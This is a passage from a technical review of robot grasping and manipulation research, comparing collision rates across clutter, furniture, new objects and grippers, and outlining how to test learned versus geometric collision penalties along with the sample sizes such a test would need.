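Success fell by 9 to 13 percentage points, while collisions rose by 20 to 30. Almost all of the increase came from hitting loose objects, and the rate of furniture collisions stayed about the same.

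For π0.5 and X-VLA, the researchers also broke down the results by number of obstacles. Most of the rise in collision rates had already happened with six obstacles, the fewest tested, and rates rose only slightly more by 15. The cluttered training scenes also had 6 to 15 obstacles, so the tests did not include any densities outside the training range.

Comparing training sets is a better guide to new clutter densities. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on 8,000 demonstrations from clean scenes, from cluttered scenes, or from an equal mix, and tested each version on 12 tasks. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

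| Training scenes | Success, clean | Success, cluttered | Collision-free success, cluttered | Cluttered successes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 71% | 24% | 16% | 66% |
| Cluttered only | 67% | 55% | 38% | 69% |
| Half of each | 78% | 50% | 36% | 72% |

The success rate of the robot trained only in clean scenes fell by two thirds when obstacles were added. The robot trained only in clutter did better in clean scenes than in clutter, and its 67% success rate there was close to the 71% of the robot trained only in clean scenes. If preference training works the same way, people should compare attempts in cluttered scenes even if the robot will sometimes work on a bare table.

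Training in clutter more than doubled the success rate in clutter, but about three in ten successes still involved a collision. This is surprising because the cluttered demonstrations came from a planner that steers around obstacles. The robots may have learned to finish the task in clutter without learning to stay clear of obstacles. With 240 cluttered attempts per version, the small differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

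New objects had less effect. In Li and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar objects and surfaces in familiar layouts, success changed by at most one point on average. The collision rate rose from 24% to 27% for π0.5 and from 27% to 32% for π0, but fell by one point for X-VLA. Rewording the instructions raised collisions by similar amounts. Unfamiliar objects and surfaces in familiar layouts therefore seem to be a fairly mild test, at least for these robots.

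A robot can also get into unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. π0.5 collided in 32% of attempts at tasks that chained several skills, compared with 19% for single skills. The additional collisions all occurred in attempts that failed. Li and colleagues think that errors build up until the robot is in situations unlike those in its training data, where it neither completes the task nor avoids obstacles. A penalty learned only from tidy, successful recordings would be least reliable in those situations.

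### Tables, boxes and shelves

Fang and colleagues' tests separate objects from furniture more clearly. OmniDex contains more than 2.6 million simulated scenes on tables, in open boxes and on shelves. A grasp is collision-free if the hand, in its final pose, touches neither the furniture nor any object other than the target. The test layouts were all new, but every type of furniture had appeared in training. The table shows the share of collision-free grasps with a single camera.

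| Scene | Familiar objects | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of table, mixed objects | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| Varied tables, mixed objects | 73.1% | 83.2% |
| Table with identical objects, spaced apart | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| Densely packed boxes | 99.1% | 95.7% |
| Shelves | 82.0% | 63.6% |

The unfamiliar objects were easier on average because the researchers had put the more difficult ones in the training set. That probably explains the improvement on varied tables. The 18-point fall on shelves is more worrying given that the new objects were easier, although the shelf scenes used a separate selection of shop products. A researcher who tested new objects only on tables would have concluded that they made no difference.

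Packed boxes had the highest collision-free rate, but only about 36% of those grasps held the object. Some of the hands may have avoided collisions by not reaching far enough into the box. A single figure can mislead readers about how well a robot handles clutter, as with CADGrasp, whose success rate was higher in crowded scenes than in sparse ones.

Fang and colleagues also found that, in a smaller set of tabletop scenes, the hand hit the supporting base in 61.26% of failures and other objects in 38.74%. About 16% of grasps in this set collided, so roughly 10% of all grasps hit the table and 6% hit a neighbouring object. If people's comparisons are mostly about toppled glasses, the resulting penalty might do nothing to reduce collisions with the table, which were more common.

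In RoboPRO, by contrast, most collisions in clutter were with loose objects. The two benchmarks count collisions differently. RoboPRO covers the whole movement and ignores light pressure on furniture. OmniDex checks only the final pose, when the fingers are often wrapped around an object on the table, so much of the table contact it counts may be harmless.

Furniture also made a large difference in tests on a real arm. Murali and colleagues compared GraspGen with two earlier systems, AnyGrasp and M2T2, and passed the best candidate grasps from each to the same motion planner. The table shows the share of grasps that succeeded.

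| System | Isolated objects | Cluttered table | Basket | Shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraspGen | 90.5% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| AnyGrasp | 85.7% | 83.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| M2T2 | 81.0% | 75.0% | 40.0% | 14.3% |

AnyGrasp matched GraspGen on the cluttered table but did much worse in the basket and on the shelf. Murali and colleagues note that AnyGrasp and M2T2 were trained on whole scenes of tabletop clutter. GraspGen takes only the target object as input and leaves the surroundings to the planner, so a new type of furniture doesn't change its input much. A preference reward trained on images of whole tabletop scenes might also do worse away from tabletops, as AnyGrasp did.

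The planner discarded colliding grasps from all three systems, so these success rates don't show which system would have collided most. The shelf figures are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests few attempts.

The best evidence on changing robots comes from *GraspGen-X* (Han, Chao and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten real gripper designs in simulation, none of them used in the system's training. Results were scored from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines accuracy with coverage. A GraspGen model trained for one gripper scored 0.126 on the others, and 0.398 when its grasps were shifted to allow for the length of the new fingers. GraspGen-X scored 0.506. It was trained on computer-generated grippers with many different shapes, and it receives 12 numbers that describe the space the fingers sweep through as they close.

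On a real arm with an unfamiliar gripper, GraspGen-X succeeded in 85.7% of attempts with isolated objects and 71.4% on a cluttered shelf, compared with 73.3% and 57.1% for the shifted GraspGen. These figures measure grasp success, not collisions, but they suggest that a learned penalty needs the gripper's shape as an input, either directly or through a clearance that software computes from it.

### A human-preference reward on new tasks

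*Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of whether a reward learned from people carries over to new tasks, though it studied style of movement rather than collisions. It used simulated five-fingered hands, which often completed tasks with twisted or overstretched fingers. In each of four rounds, five people compared 1,000 pairs of videos, choosing the more human-like movement or saying they weren't sure. After each round, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model, fine-tuned the hands with it and recorded new movements.

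The researchers then tried the reward model on four new tasks, including catching a pen and placing an egg. The hands first learned each task with an ordinary task reward and were then fine-tuned with the learned reward added. The same five people compared the results.

| Tasks | Chose fine-tuned | Chose original | Not sure | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 used in training | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 55% | 47% |
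| 4 new | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 48% | 47% |

Excluding unsure answers, people chose the fine-tuned hands 2.7 times as often as the original ones on the training tasks and 1.9 times as often on the new tasks. The Bradley–Terry gap fell from 0.98 to 0.65, so about two thirds of the effect remained. This is encouraging, but it comes from only four new tasks and from judges whose own preferences had shaped the reward.

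The reward model probably carried over because its input was only the hand's joint angles and finger commands over about a third of a second, with no information about objects or furniture. Twisted fingers produce the same input whether the hand is holding a pen or an egg. For the same reason, the model could never have learned to avoid a glass. A collision penalty needs information about the surroundings, but each added input could give the model a proxy to learn in place of collisions. Limiting the input to the clearance and the kind of object nearby might be a reasonable compromise.

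Ding and colleagues also saw over-optimisation. They tried training the hands on the learned reward alone, with a penalty for drifting away from the original policy, much as FDPP does. The learned reward rose, but the hands became very bad at their tasks. Adding a scaled-down learned reward to the task reward worked better. This keeps the robot useful, but advocates of a separate constraint object that task success can then compensate for a poor score on the learned reward.

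### A decisive test

A good experiment would have different penalties choose from the same candidates. For each scene, one generator would propose 100 grasps, and each of three methods would pick one:

- a learned penalty, fitted to people's comparisons, with camera data as its input
- a geometric penalty with a fixed margin
- a combined penalty, in which software measures the clearance and people's comparisons set the weight for each kind of object

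All three should use the same estimate of whether a grip will hold and the same depth images. The images should have realistic gaps and errors, because a geometric penalty with a perfect map would easily outperform the others. The motion planner shouldn't discard colliding grasps, as it did in the GraspGen tests, since that would hide the differences between the penalties. Because this would allow collisions, most of the work would have to be done in simulation or with cheap glasses.

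People would compare attempts only on tables with, say, up to five objects. The researchers would then test familiar and new objects, each at familiar and higher densities. Shelves and a wider gripper could then be tested separately. Changing one thing at a time would show which change caused a failure.

Before testing, the researchers should adjust the strength of each penalty so that all three methods have the same success rate in familiar scenes. Otherwise, a method could reduce collisions by choosing cautious grasps that drop the mug. They should report collision-free success as well as collisions. They should also record what the robot touched and how hard, because a geometric penalty might produce fewer contacts overall while the combined penalty breaks fewer glasses. Repeating the test with 10 and 1,000 candidates would show whether collisions rise as the scores improve, which would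 be a sign of over-optimisation.

The number of attempts depends on the difference the researchers hope to detect. For collision rates p₁ and p₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts with each method. For a fall from 10% to 5%, n is about 430. Three methods in four conditions would need about 5,200 attempts, or 86 hours on a real arm at one minute each. Testing only the hardest condition on the arm would take about 22 hours.

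Testing every method on the same scenes can reduce the number of scenes needed. Suppose two methods both collide in 4% of scenes, only the worse one collides in another 6%, and only the better one in another 1%. Their collision rates are still 10% and 5%, but about 220 scenes are enough to detect the difference, because scenes where both methods have the same outcome no longer add noise.

Testing whether the benefit lasts is harder than detecting it in the first place, because researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own uncertainty. If a penalty cuts collisions from 10% to 5% in familiar scenes and makes no difference in new ones, detecting that change in the benefit takes about 1,000 attempts per method in each condition, or fewer if both methods are tested on the same scenes. A significant result in familiar scenes and an insignificant one in new scenes would not be enough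 to show that the benefit had disappeared.

A short demonstration without collisions is weak evidence that collisions are rare. A robot with a true collision rate of 6% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 50 attempts without one. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 consecutive attempts without a collision.
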